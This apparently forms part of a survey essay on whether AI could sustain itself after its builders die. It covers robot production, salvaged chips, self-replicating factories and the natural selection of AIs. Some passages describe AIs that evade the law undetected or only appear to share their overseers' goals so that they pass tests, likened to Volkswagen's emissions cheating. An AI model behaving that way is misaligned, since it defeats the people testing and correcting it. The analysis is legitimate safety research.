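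Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate the growth in production if robots as good as human bodies existed and their production was doubling every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall quite predictably once a product has taken off, but he had doubts about reliability. Ten years ago, Waymo's self-driving car software could handle 99% of cases, and it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%. Lee expects it to take ten to twenty years to get from the first robot with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones.

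Cotra's ten years looks barely possible on the numbers alone. If companies made 10,000 suitable robots this year and doubled production every year, they would have made about 20 million in total after ten more years, which is around the bottom of the "tens of millions" of people. But if each robot lasted only a year, about half of them would still be working. So the doubling would have to start almost at once, and the robots would have to be good enough and last. Lee doubts these things.

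They also disagree about the last 1% of tasks. A robot bolted to a factory floor can often do most of a job more cheaply than a humanoid can, if a person brings it parts and repairs it. Lee therefore expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job and hire people for the rest. That works well for a company, but an AI whose builders had died would need to automate the remaining tasks too.

Cotra suggested that an AI civilisation might need millions of robots but only thousands of people. Lee thought thousands of people was far too few, because the leftover tasks are scattered around the world. Somebody has to climb telephone poles and crawl under buildings to connect cables, and if a part depends on a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. He was unsure whether the work would take millions of people or hundreds of millions. He agreed that AI might be able to run a society by telling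 people what to do through earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace those people.

Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining small jobs together. She compares them to language models, which learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at about the same time, after training on a very broad range of text. If she is right, nobody has to find it profitable to automate each job separately. Perhaps the most important question in the debate is whether robot skills will generalise as language skills did, and so far there is much less evidence about robots than about language models.

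Demand for AI chips is already straining TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced ones, so Cotra expects strong pressure to automate chip factories. Lee is less sure because he expects the routine work there is already automated and people are mainly needed to fix the machines. Cotra also argues in Planned Obsolescence that once AI had the necessary abilities, regulation and physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by no more than a couple of years.

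Lee's best counterexample is Starship, a company whose small delivery robots already worked well when he visited six years before the debate. The company has grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though they needed no major breakthrough. But Starship's profit margins are low, so it may be a poor guide to an industry as profitable as AI chips.

Robots might not be needed. Cotra thinks a superintelligent AI could direct laboratory research that led straight to her microscopic self-copying machines. Lee does not rule this out, but he thinks it could take decades.

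Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch over the next two or three years. Cotra would like to see graphs of how good robot hands are and how many humanoids companies make. She would want to know whether anybody could build an excellent hand for $100 million, because that would show whether the obstacle is knowledge or cost. If general-purpose robotics stagnated, she would push back her forecast for the robot route. Lee would watch how many humanoids there are, what they can do and, above all, what they cost to buy and repair. Cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands would count as evidence against him, since people could redesign machines to have bigger knobs.

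Lee gives more weight to humanoid robots than Cotra does. If robotics advanced quickly but few companies bought humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role. Cotra would count any kind of robot, as long as automation was spreading through the industries that AI depends on. She wants somebody to map those industries in detail and track how many people could die without affecting the AIs. Until then, both forecasts rest mostly on judgement.

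If everybody died ten years from now, Cotra would give the AIs better than even odds of carrying on, and Lee would give them less than one in ten. But Lee also thinks there is an 80 to 90% chance that AI will eventually become self-sufficient, so even on his view the dependence argument will probably stop holding.

### Living on salvage

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, complained in a comment on the AI Impacts post that it was written without any attempt to think like an AI that wanted to solve these problems. He accepted that an AI would need people for some time, but thought the post left out obvious ways to get round part of the difficulty.

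One way an AI could outlast its builders is by needing much less hardware. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) returns to an old scenario in which a small team builds an AI that quickly becomes superintelligent using very little computing power, like a "brain in a box in a basement". In the discussion of the post, this scenario became a reply to the dependence argument. In the hypothetical case, everybody dies, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a single chip with a solar panel for power and two robots it can operate remotely.

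A grid failure would not stop this AI. It could send its robots to collect more chips and panels, and each new set would run another copy. Ordinary houses contain GPUs, and data centres contain many more. The robots could repair each other and build more robots from scrap. They might not need good hands, since students have built fingerless robots for about $20,000 that can cook a meal when a person controls them.

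Solar panels can work for about thirty years. The chips might also last for decades if the AI kept them clean and cool, and the coolest GPUs in the Titan supercomputer give this some support. Meanwhile, the copies could slowly rebuild industry. They could draw circuits with electron beams instead of reproducing today's chip factories, which people designed to make chips cheaply and in huge numbers. Drawing circuits this way is very slow but needs much simpler machines, and the copies could make up for the slowness by building millions of these machines.

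A sceptic in the discussion objected that the power stations would fail within weeks. The sceptic then realised that the AI had its own solar panel, and agreed that it could rebuild the supply chains, though slowly and with difficulty.

Spare chips would probably give a small AI much longer to relearn chipmaking than the 83-year figure suggests. Suppose the AI collected a million chips but ran only 1,000 at a time, replacing each one when it failed. With an average working life of six years, the collection would last about 6,000 years if the chips in storage did not deteriorate. In practice, moisture would corrode their metal, and other components would age even without power. Nobody knows how many would still work after several centuries, since the first integrated circuits date only from the late 1950s.

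The reply assumes that an AI as capable as a brilliant person can run on one chip or a few. Today's most capable models need far more. If each copy needed a thousand chips, the AI would have to find and power a data centre before it could copy itself, and it would again depend on large-scale power and cooling.

It also assumes that the AI has working robots and its own power supply when the people die. Many home solar systems switch off when the grid fails, and an AI without robots could not rewire them. The robots would also have to repair and build other robots from salvaged parts, which is much harder than cooking a meal, and Lee doubts that robots will be able to do similar work soon.

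If all of this held, the AI could survive the loss of its builders, but it might not improve much for a long time. A thousand old chips would have to run the repairs, the search for materials and the effort to relearn chipmaking, which would leave little computing power for research into better AI.

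## The case that selection would turn it into something else

Even if the machines rebuild their industry and go on making more machines for thousands of years, the AI that began the line could disappear without any disaster. Each round of copying might bring small differences, some versions would spread faster than others, and eventually the machines might have little in common with the first AI except that they descend from it.

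Software already changes in roughly this way. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives the example of web browsers. Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer both lost their users to browsers that worked better, so web browsers have persisted without them. Microsoft retired Internet Explorer in 2022, and its replacement runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

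### What natural selection needs

The geneticist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. Individuals have to differ, later ones have to resemble earlier ones, and some kinds have to spread faster than others. Hendrycks stresses that these conditions don't require DNA or even reproduction. An idea, for example, can spread and change because people imitate one another.

He supports this with the Price equation, which describes how a trait changes over time and contains no biology. Let z measure some trait of each AI in a population, such as the share of its resources that it devotes to the original goal. Let w be the number of successors that each AI leaves, W the average of w, and δ the difference in the trait between an AI and its successors. In one generation, the average trait Z changes by

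ΔZ = Cov(w, z)/W + E(wδ)/W.

The covariance term measures the effect of selection. It is negative if AIs that devote more to the original goal leave fewer successors, and zero if all the AIs are alike. The other term covers changes between an AI and its successors through copying errors, learning or deliberate redesign.

How fast selection works depends on how long a generation lasts. Suppose one AI in a million has a change that lets it leave 1% more successors than the others. Its descendants will make up half the population after about 1,390 generations. If a generation is the six-year life of a chip, that takes about 8,300 years. If the AIs replace their software every day, it takes less than four years. Hendrycks imagines AIs that modify themselves up to thousands of times an hour, and at that rate it could take less than an hour and a half. All of these times are short compared with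 a million years.

Whether the conditions hold depends on what is doing the copying. Software copies so accurately that selection may have no differences to act on. If 10,000 machines run the same file, the machines with the best power supplies will last longest, but their survival won't change the file.

Machine parts, by contrast, differ a good deal, because they wear out and no two factories are quite alike. But a scratched motor does not pass its scratch on to new motors. Factories work from designs, so a difference will usually carry over only if it gets into a design, a tool or a factory's settings.

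Rival AI systems could easily meet all three conditions. They would start with different designs and goals, each would build successors like itself, and some would get more chips than others.

### Competition between AIs

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, expects there to be many different AIs, because specialised systems suit different users and a varied group of models makes fewer mistakes than a single one. He also thinks inheritance is hard to avoid. Even an AI trained from scratch will resemble earlier ones if its developers reuse the same data and design.

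He expects the most successful AIs to be selfish, in the sense that they spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught breaking the law. The second AI has more options, so it will generally do better, and other companies will want one like it.

In this account, companies and armies that want to beat their rivals do most of the selecting. Without the builders, nobody would be choosing between products, and an AI would gain nothing from flattering its users, one of the traits Hendrycks predicts. But AIs would still need electricity, chips and repairs. An AI that gave up its chips whenever another AI had a better use for them would tend to dwindle, while one that kept its chips and took more would tend to grow. Hendrycks thinks this competition would hurt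 the AIs themselves, since arms races waste resources and often leave nobody better off.

One objection is that a single coordinated system would have no competitors. Hendrycks accepts that "unprecedented global and economic coordination" could prevent natural selection, and the dominant institution that Forethought describes would provide that coordination. If one authority decided which AIs to build, an AI could not multiply just by seizing chips.

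Hendrycks doubts that a shared goal is enough, though, because large systems delegate work to parts that develop goals of their own. In 2010 the US Department of Agriculture urged Americans to eat more cheese while another part of the government urged them to eat less saturated fat. The division that ran an AI institution's power stations might similarly start to protect its own budget. Even parts that agreed on everything could produce a result that none of them wanted. The economist Thomas Schelling showed with a simple model that neighbourhoods can become highly segregated even if every resident wants some diversity.

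Such conflicts would make the institution less efficient, but they would not necessarily make it evolve. It would evolve only if the power division's bad habits spread or outlasted attempts to remove them. If the centre could replace the whole division with a fresh copy of the original AI, the habits would not accumulate.

The centre would still be selecting, because it would keep the AIs that passed its tests. A plant breeder also selects, and usually gets the crop he wants, but he can only breed for what he can measure. An AI that merely appeared to share the institution's goal would pass as easily as one that actually shared it. Hendrycks compares such an AI to Volkswagen's cars that ran cleanly only during emissions tests.

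### Substrate needs convergence

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen think that even a single AI with no rivals would evolve away from its goals. They call their argument substrate needs convergence. It is unusually relevant here because, according to *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, it concerns machine ecosystems that are fully self-sufficient and persist over time.

In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen begins with the fact that parts wear out, so an AI that maintains itself must include mines, chemical plants and chip factories as well as software. This collection keeps changing as the AI learns new code, builds new hardware and connects old parts in new ways.

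Every change has side effects, and some will happen to help the part that caused them. For example, a scheduling program might slightly overestimate how many chips of a certain kind a factory needs. The factory would make more of those chips, which would run more copies of the program. This could happen without anyone intending it and without the program having any goal of its own. Parts with such effects would become more common whether or not they served the AI's goal, and would eventually make up most of the system.

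Greater intelligence might not prevent this. Ellen points to *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that infects rats and changes their brains so that they stop fearing the smell of cats. When a cat eats an infected rat, it becomes the parasite's next host. A rat is far more capable than a single-celled parasite, but it can't detect what the parasite is doing.

Landry and Ellen are mainly worried that machines would make the Earth uninhabitable, since the conditions that suit chip factories are often deadly to organisms. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years. If so, an AI with the goal of protecting life would have lost control of its own effects by then. Ellen gives reasons why it could happen so quickly, including that machines can reproduce parts in days or months and can reuse existing functions, but does not show how Landry arrived at the number.

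*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* sets out the argument in nine steps. The most contentious is the fifth, that protecting the AI's original goals would take more control than any system could have. The post supports this step with an analogy. The molecules in a gas move chaotically, but their movements average out, so the pressure is easy to predict. When three bodies orbit one another, by contrast, tiny errors in a prediction grow exponentially. If an AI's effects on the world behaved like the three bodies, no model of them would stay accurate for long. The post claims only that the argument is plausible and does not try to prove the fifth step. People on both sides of the discussion below the post identified that step as the crux.

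One reply is that an AI could remove the variation that selection needs. A commenter on Ellen's post suggested that many copies could keep checking one another's entire software and switch off any copy that had changed. The commenter thought that selection would then need an exponentially long time to preserve even one wrong bit. Ellen answered that methods for correcting individual bits do not extend to vaguer faults, such as a neural network's false beliefs or an unexpected interaction between automated factories. Removing the harmful variants that the AI could detect would also leave the undetectable ones to spread.

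The AI could stop a variant from spreading without catching every copy. If a variant leaves 1% more successors than the original, the AI has to remove about 1% of the variant's copies in each generation. If it leaves 50% more, the AI has to remove a third. But if the AI cannot recognise the variant, even a tiny advantage is enough for it to spread. Landry and Ellen's argument therefore depends on an undetectable variant with an advantage eventually appearing, whatever the AI does, which may be true but which nobody in these discussions has shown.

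In the comments on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, one critic said that the argument assumed an "incompetent superintelligence" that put too little effort into monitoring itself. The critic also suspected that any proof would rely on infinite time. This second objection is weaker here, since a million years would give rare failures many chances to occur.

Another critic pointed out that engineers already run complicated systems with very low failure rates. They keep backups and avoid pushing the systems to their limits, so small errors cancel out instead of compounding. A defender of the argument replied that a Boeing aircraft had lost a door in flight even though two earlier crashes had led to more controls. The example shows that engineers overlook things, but Landry and Ellen's argument requires faults that contribute to their own spread, and losing a door on one aircraft does not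 cause others to lose theirs.

An AI might also notice the danger and rebuild itself from different materials. Ellen replies that any standardised hardware would face the same pressures, and that something built like living tissue would no longer be an artificial intelligence in the relevant sense. But an AI that kept its goals when it changed materials would have lost only its old hardware, so it would still count as having lasted.

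### Selection at the edge of an expansion

Competition might be hardest to prevent among AIs that had spread too far apart to police one another. The economist Robin Hanson (1998) modelled this situation in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, although his colonists could be of any kind. They travel between "oases" such as stars. At each oasis, a colony grows for a while and then launches "seeds" to start new colonies elsewhere. The first seed to reach an oasis keeps it.

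If seeds travel a distance x and there is a time T between one colony and the next, the colonists advance at an average speed of x/T. Let R be the resources a colony has for making seeds, C the cost of each seed, and A the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. The number of seeds that arrive is

G = R/(CA).

The leading colonists are those who make x/T as large as possible while keeping G at 1 or more. Suppose a colony launches 1,000 seeds and 100 arrive. If it had launched fewer seeds sooner, its descendants would have been further ahead. Colonists who do this overtake those who don't, until on average only one seed from each colony survives and going any faster would make them die out.

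Hanson concludes that the colonists at the front would mainly value whatever kept them there. He compares them to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. If colonists who fell behind kept their ancestors' preferences, they would try to catch up instead of building stable civilisations where they were. An AI that set out to create something lasting at every star would have few descendants at the front.

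Hanson says his model assumes that the colonists' values vary or can change, that the colonies act independently, and that nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed oases. An AI that copied one goal accurately might not meet the first assumption. When someone suggested in an email discussion of the paper that mutations would produce squatters behind the pioneers, Hanson replied that this was plausible but that it was unclear how much such entities would mutate.

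In the same discussion, Wei Dai (1998) suggested that colonists with a common ancestor could enforce property rights among themselves. Hanson pointed out that it would be very hard to catch anyone who slipped ahead, since the effort required would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. He also thought colonists in each region would still fear falling behind neighbouring regions. Dai answered that the pressure might then apply only at the borders, leaving the interiors relatively untouched.

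A decade later, in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) wrote that the kinds of colonist who prevailed would depend on how strongly our descendants coordinated. He also expected that even a moderately developed colony would take far fewer resources to defend than to invade. If so, slower colonists could keep what they had settled, and the fastest would win only new territory.

Another reply is that there would be a race, but it wouldn't change anybody's goals. An AI that wanted to fill the universe with art could first expand as fast as possible, and start on the art once there was nowhere left to claim. Until then it would behave just like an AI that wanted only to expand. Its probes would have to carry extra instructions, but these would add very little mass. Even if the instructions slowed the probes by one part in a trillion, they would be only a hundredth of a light year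 behind after travelling ten billion light years.

Such a small handicap could still matter after an enormous number of generations. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, notes that Hanson's model has many generations because its colonists make short journeys. If a civilisation sent probes straight to distant galaxies, selection would have fewer generations to act on.

The reply works less well for goals that cannot wait. Suppose one AI's economy grows by 3% a year, and another's grows by 2.7% because it uses some of its resources to preserve forests. If they start out equal, the first economy will be about 18 times larger after 1,000 years. Neither could keep growing at that rate for so long on Earth, since 3% a year for 1,000 years would multiply an economy nearly seven trillion times. Preserving forests would therefore put the AI at the greatest disadvantage during an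 early period of rapid growth.

### How learning creates variation

Perfect copying does not keep AIs the same if they go on learning. If one of two identical AIs runs a dam and the other runs a mine, they will have different memories, skills and habits after ten years. If the mine does especially well, other AIs may copy the memories of the AI that runs it, along with any habits unrelated to mining. All of Lewontin's conditions would then hold, even if no file had ever been corrupted.

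A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, written with Westover and Khandelwal, presents a related hypothesis that AI systems may become misaligned after enough successive modifications. One example is an AI with the long-term memory it needs to learn about new research topics over several months. The author does not think the hypothesis always holds.

If the AI reset its copies to earlier versions, as Forethought suggests, it would lose useful knowledge along with the bad habits and would have trouble improving. It could instead inspect each lesson before sharing it, but then the safety of its goals would depend on how reliable those inspections were.

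An AI with no rivals could learn slowly and carefully, or stop learning altogether. An AI with rivals might not have that choice, because a rival that learned faster would probably take its resources. The case for selection is therefore strongest when several AIs compete and all keep learning, and weakest for the stagnant, unified civilisation that Forethought considers the most likely to last.

### When some of the copies turn on the others

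Several researchers have modelled what would happen if self-replicating probes (spacecraft that build copies of themselves from local material) produced mutants that used other probes as raw material. The models treat the original probes as prey and the mutants as predators.

Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, simulated 500 stars with probes travelling between neighbouring ones. Leaving out the travel, the number of prey R and predators P at each star, in thousands, follow the Lotka-Volterra equations that biologists use for animals:

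dR/dt = bR(1 − R/K) − dRP

dP/dt = eRP − mP.

Here b is the rate at which the prey multiply, K is the number of prey that local resources can support, and d measures how quickly predators destroy them. The predators multiply at a rate e for each thousand prey and break down at a rate m. Predators can build copies only from prey, so when prey become scarce, predator numbers fall and the prey recover.

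If the prey have unlimited resources at a single star, the predator and prey populations rise and fall in a cycle of about 8.6 million years. If resources are limited, the swings die down. With Forgan's values, the prey at an isolated star would settle at about 1,000, though its resources could support 20,000. In the full network, some simulations reached a steady state and others kept fluctuating. Large numbers of prey survived in all of them, so the original line would shrink but not die out.

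Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, objected that a mutant would probably still be able to use ordinary raw materials. Foxes starve without rabbits, but a probe that can eat other probes can presumably also eat asteroids. They left out the travel between stars and added this second food supply, along with a small rate B at which originals turn into mutants. With x originals and y mutants, their equations are

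dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx.

The new term Ay, the growth that mutants get from raw materials, changes the outcome. As long as A is larger than their death rate γ, the mutants keep multiplying however few originals are left. The originals begin to decline once y exceeds (α − B)/β, and they never recover.

The mutants can drive the originals to extinction even if they are worse at using raw materials. In one of the paper's examples, this happens when the originals grow at a rate of 0.99 on raw materials and the mutants at only 0.75. The total number of probes keeps growing exponentially. If the mutants can eat only originals, both kinds survive, either in cycles or at steady numbers.

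Chen and colleagues expect this to happen repeatedly, with each new predator replacing the last. Their model most clearly shows how a line of machines could flourish while every version of it died out. However, it assumes that mutants have the advantage whenever they meet originals. Originals that recognised and destroyed the first few mutants might avoid the process.

The original probes could also survive by spreading outward ahead of any mutants. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) treats the originals as a disk that expands from their home. A mutant starts a new disk later, from a single point, and its descendants have to stop to copy themselves just as the originals do. The mutants' disk therefore always stays smaller, and in infinite space they can never catch all the originals. This would not help machines confined to the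 Earth, where the originals would soon run out of room to spread.

None of these models estimates how often a successful predator would arise, but in the model of Chen and colleagues a single mutation can end the original line. Machines that made a trillion copies over their whole history would need a risk below about one in a hundred trillion per copy to have a 99% chance of never producing such a mutant.

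## What machines would need to run and rebuild their own industry

The models of mutant probes assume that machines can build copies of themselves. Nobody has made a machine that can do this from raw materials, and some people have argued that nobody could. One argument is that machines can only make things simpler than themselves, since an assembly line can make a car but no number of cars can make an assembly line. Another is that a machine would need a description of itself to work from. The description would be part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of itself, and so on for ever.

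John von Neumann answered both arguments in the 1940s and 1950s. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the proceedings of a 1980 NASA summer study, explains how and then presents a design for a real factory that could copy itself.

### A machine that carries its own description

Von Neumann's machine has four parts. A constructor, A, can build any machine from standard components when given its description. A copier, B, duplicates descriptions without acting on them. A controller, C, switches the other two on and off in the right order. The fourth part is a tape that holds a description of A, B and C, written D(A+B+C).

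The controller first runs the constructor, which follows the tape and builds a new A, B and C. This new machine is physically complete, but its tape is blank. The controller then runs the copier, which copies the old tape onto the blank one, and the controller switches the new machine on. The result is A + B + C + D(A+B+C), the same as the original machine and its tape.

The machine therefore uses the same tape twice, once as instructions and once as a string of symbols. If it only followed the tape, its offspring would have no instructions and couldn't reproduce. If it only copied the tape, it would end up with a lot of tape and no offspring. And because the copier doesn't need to understand the tape, the tape doesn't have to describe itself, so the infinite regress never starts. Living cells do much the same with DNA, which they read to make proteins and copy when they divide. (Von Neumann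 had the idea before anybody knew the structure of DNA.)

To make his argument rigorous, John von Neumann worked out a version on a grid of squares, as the mathematician Stan Ulam had suggested. Each square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its own state and those of its four neighbours. Von Neumann proved that a pattern on this grid could do anything a general-purpose computer can, and could also build other patterns, including copies of itself. So a machine can, at least in principle, make something as complicated as itself. He largely left open whether such machines could improve over generations.

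Von Neumann's physical model of a self-copying machine floated in a sea of spare parts, picking them out one at a time and throwing back those it didn't need. Somebody else had made the parts, and copying is much easier for a machine when the parts it is given are already complex. Freitas and Gilbreath give the extreme case of a robot that only inserts a fuse into an otherwise finished robot, which is reproduction in a sense, but a trivial one. A robot factory that buys its chips and motors does something similar on a larger scale.

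### NASA's factory on the Moon

The NASA team asked what a factory would need if nobody supplied the parts. In its design, a "seed" of 100 tonnes, roughly the combined payload of four Apollo missions, lands on the Moon and makes another 100 tonnes of its own equipment every year. Some robots melt lunar soil into paving slabs for the floor, and others dig up soil that a chemical plant separates into elements. Workshops turn the elements into parts, which other robots assemble. A roof of solar cells supplies about 1.7 megawatts.

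These figures are rough. The team picked 100 tonnes partly because rockets could plausibly carry it, and one year was just a trial value. Its estimates for the separate subsystems added up to anywhere from 63 to 146 tonnes, and from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. The tape looks like the easy part, because a full description of the factory, including maps of the site, would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone.

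If the factory doubled every year, it would be making about 13 million tonnes a year by its eighteenth year. If all existing units worked together on each new one, so that it could start helping sooner, the factory would grow about 2.7-fold a year instead of doubling. It would then be making 3.7 billion tonnes a year, roughly what all human industry produced at the time.

All of this requires closure, meaning that the factory can supply everything it needs to build itself. For energy, the solar roof has to produce enough power to make its own replacement and run everything else. For information, the computers have to run the whole process without help from Earth, including the steps that need the tacit knowledge Cotra and Lee disagree about. For parts, the factory has to be able to make every piece of itself.

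The factory also has to make each part fast enough to replace those that fail. If chips last six years on average, a factory can keep six times its yearly output running. An AI that needed a million working chips would therefore have to make about 167,000 a year.

When engineers find a part that the factory can't make, they can add a machine to make it, but the factory may not be able to make some of that machine's parts either. If each added machine requires m more on average, the average total needed for the original part is 1 + m + m² + ... machines. This total grows without limit if m is 1 or more. If m is below 1, it equals 1/(1 − m), which is two machines at m = 0.5 and ten at m = 0.9.

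In an earlier NASA memorandum, *Self-replicating systems*, von Tiesenhausen and Darbro (1980) argued that the list must end, because existing machines contain a finite number of kinds of part and a finite number of machines make them. This is true, but the list might still include most of the machines in the world. Freitas and Gilbreath said that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown, and nobody seems to have worked it out since.

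### The last few per cent

The estimate of 90 to 96% closure often credited to the NASA study comes from earlier studies of space factories that would make other products rather than copies of themselves. The remaining 4 to 10% would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", which are light but hard to make, such as ball bearings, precision instruments and microchips.

For a factory with a reliable supplier, 96% is excellent. For one whose builders have died, it only delays the end. Suppose the factory can make a share c of the mass of everything it builds, and has a stock S of imported parts that nobody will replenish. Every tonne it builds uses up 1 − c tonnes of the stock, so the most it can ever build is

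S/(1 − c).

At 96% closure, a factory could make all but 4% of its machinery by mass, so 100 tonnes of imported parts would be enough for 2,500 tonnes of new machinery. Once those parts ran out, the factory could neither grow nor repair itself.

The table shows how long the same 100 tonnes would last if a 100-tonne factory doubled every year, and how long if it stayed the same size and replaced a tenth of itself each year.

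| Closure | Total output | Time until growth stops | Time until repairs stop, without growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 tonnes | 3.5 years | 100 years |
| 96% | 2,500 tonnes | 4.7 years | 250 years |
| 99.9% | 100,000 tonnes | 10 years | 10,000 years |
| 99.999% | 10 million tonnes | 17 years | 1 million years |

Growth uses up the factory's stock of imported parts so quickly that higher closure adds little time. At 99.9% closure the factory needs only a fortieth as many imported parts as at 96%, but it can grow for only about five years longer. If it only maintained itself, the same increase in closure would add nearly 10,000 years, though stored chips and bearings would probably corrode long before then.

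Mass is also a poor measure of what is missing. At 99.999% closure, a 100-tonne factory would contain one kilogram of imported parts, but that kilogram could include all of its chips. The formula applies to each kind of part separately, and the factory stops when it runs out of any essential part.

The obvious solution is to make the industry more self-sufficient while its supplier still exists. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) takes this approach and roughly estimates the mass and time a lunar industry would need to become self-sustaining. It predicts that most of the necessary progress will be in robotics and 3D printing. Builders who chose to hand control to an AI could do the same for its industry on Earth.

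Using fewer ingredients would also help. Freitas and Zachary (1981), in a paper based on the NASA study, calculated how many kilograms of soil the factory must process to get enough of one element for a kilogram of machinery:

R = O/(E × I).

Here O is the element's share of the machinery, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which they assumed to be 0.93. Iron makes up 13.2% of the soil in the Moon's dark plains, so machinery that was half iron would need about four kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machinery. Copper makes up 14.4 parts per million of the soil, so machinery that was 0.1% copper would need 75 kilograms.

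The factory can extract several elements from the same soil, so the scarcest one determines how much soil it needs. If it used the 84 elements that American industry used in the 1970s, it would need 2,984 kilograms of soil for every kilogram of machinery. The NASA design uses only 18 elements and would need 45 kilograms.

### How fast an automated economy could grow

On Earth, an AI might start with far more than 100 tonnes of machinery. World industry already makes all its own machines, so it has closure if we count the people who work in it. If robots could do all of those people's jobs, an automated version would also have closure, and it wouldn't need to be small enough to fit on a rocket.

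Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, has estimated how fast such an economy could grow. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, starts from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it holds. He then uses another of von Neumann's ideas, a method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can expand. If there were only one industry and it reinvested everything, that rate would be

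g = (1 − a)/k,

where a is the share of output that goes on materials, energy and replacing worn-out equipment, and k is the amount of equipment it takes to produce one unit of output a year. If a were 0.5 and k were 0.7, the economy would grow at a rate of 0.71 a year and would double about once a year.

Binder's result for the real tables is also about one year, using the production methods of 2017 with robots in place of workers. It stays well under two years when construction delays are included, and giving up fossil fuels would bring it closer to two. Growth would be slower at first because there are so few robots. Electricity generation, for example, would take about four years to double.

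For an AI that only had to last, the growth rate of its industry would measure how much damage it could repair. An economy able to double every year could instead lose half its equipment every year and stay the same size.

However, the tables can't show whether the lack of one small part would stop everything, since each industry in them covers many products. Binder says that if AI couldn't do one task in 20, production could still grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because people could leave the other 19 tasks to machines. This is the closure formula again, with human workers as the imported part, since 1/(1 − 0.95) is 20. But if those people had died, S and the output would both be zero.

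In an interview for Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder also discusses why a fast-growing economy would favour cheap, disposable infrastructure. If the builders died during such a boom, the AI might inherit many factories and power stations that nobody designed to last.

### How many robots there are

Very few of the robots Binder's economy would need exist yet. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. They also made about 570,000 robotic arms and 33 million wheeled robots, most of which were vacuum cleaners. Production of humanoids is doubling every six months, but Denain and Rivière don't think the trend is reliable, because most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Epoch AI notes elsewhere that the large majority of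 industrial robots in use still follow a script or have a person controlling them.

The part in shortest supply is the reducer, a precision gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak spin into a slower, stronger one. A typical humanoid robot needs 20 to 40. Even if every reducer of the two scarcest types went into humanoids, the world would make enough for only about 500,000 robots a year. Better hands might make the shortage worse, since each hand of Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 actuators, the devices that move its joints.

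Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots become useful enough to cause a huge surge in demand at the end of 2027. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere, and the makers of reducers would have to expand as well. They think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI. At ten million a year, manufacturers could make that many humanoids in a few years.

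But the number of robots is a poor guide to closure. The study assumes that human engineers and workers run everything, and mostly sets aside the possibility of robots building robots. Factories that made ten million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 staff, not counting the people who made the components. Even a hundred million robots could not be replaced as they wore out if they couldn't make reducers.

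Yamakawa's *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024) lists 21 technologies that an AI would need to look after itself, including self-repair, energy supply, spare parts and self-replication. He compiled the list with help from ChatGPT, then had language models rate how difficult each technology would be to achieve with different amounts of human help, from 1 (a few months to several years) to 5 (possibly more than a century).

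In four of the five runs, the difficulty ratings rose as human help decreased, and self-replication was among the hardest technologies. For AIs alone on Earth, the estimates in two of these runs were a century or more for many of the technologies, while in the other two they were several decades to a century for nearly all of them. In the fifth run, the pattern was reversed. Most of the technologies were rated easiest for AIs in space without any people, and the estimate was that these AIs might develop them within a few decades.

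Two of the runs that disagreed used the same model, Google's Gemini, in a similar setting. A method that can give opposite answers to the same question is weak evidence for either, and Yamakawa warns against trusting the predictions too much. His list is probably more useful than the ratings, because engineers can check it against real machines.

### A metallurgist's doubts

Peter Marinko, a metallurgist with a career in industrial process engineering, thinks discussions of self-copying machines usually skip the hardest part. *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Marinko, 2026) is about spacecraft that would build copies of themselves from asteroid material, but several of his objections apply to any industry run by machines.

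Marinko starts with ore. On Earth, the usual ways of concentrating metal from rock rely on gravity, water and air, which an asteroid lacks. Smelting the metal then takes a furnace with a heat-resistant lining, and making that lining takes another furnace. Marinko knows of no study that works out the whole loop at the level of actual industrial processes.

The missing few per cent trouble him more. Wire insulation is a simple product, but nearly all of it is plastic from the petrochemical industry, which depends on carbon that living things concentrated over hundreds of millions of years. A modern chip factory uses tens of thousands of specialised inputs. He suggests that fitting one into a 100-tonne seed "may be the entire problem".

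Finally, materials age even when they are not in use. Metals slowly deform, solder joints change as atoms drift through them, and tin grows fine whiskers that can short-circuit electronics. Marinko says we have almost no evidence of machines lasting beyond about 50 years. His example is the Voyager spacecraft, which have kept going with backup systems and some instruments switched off.

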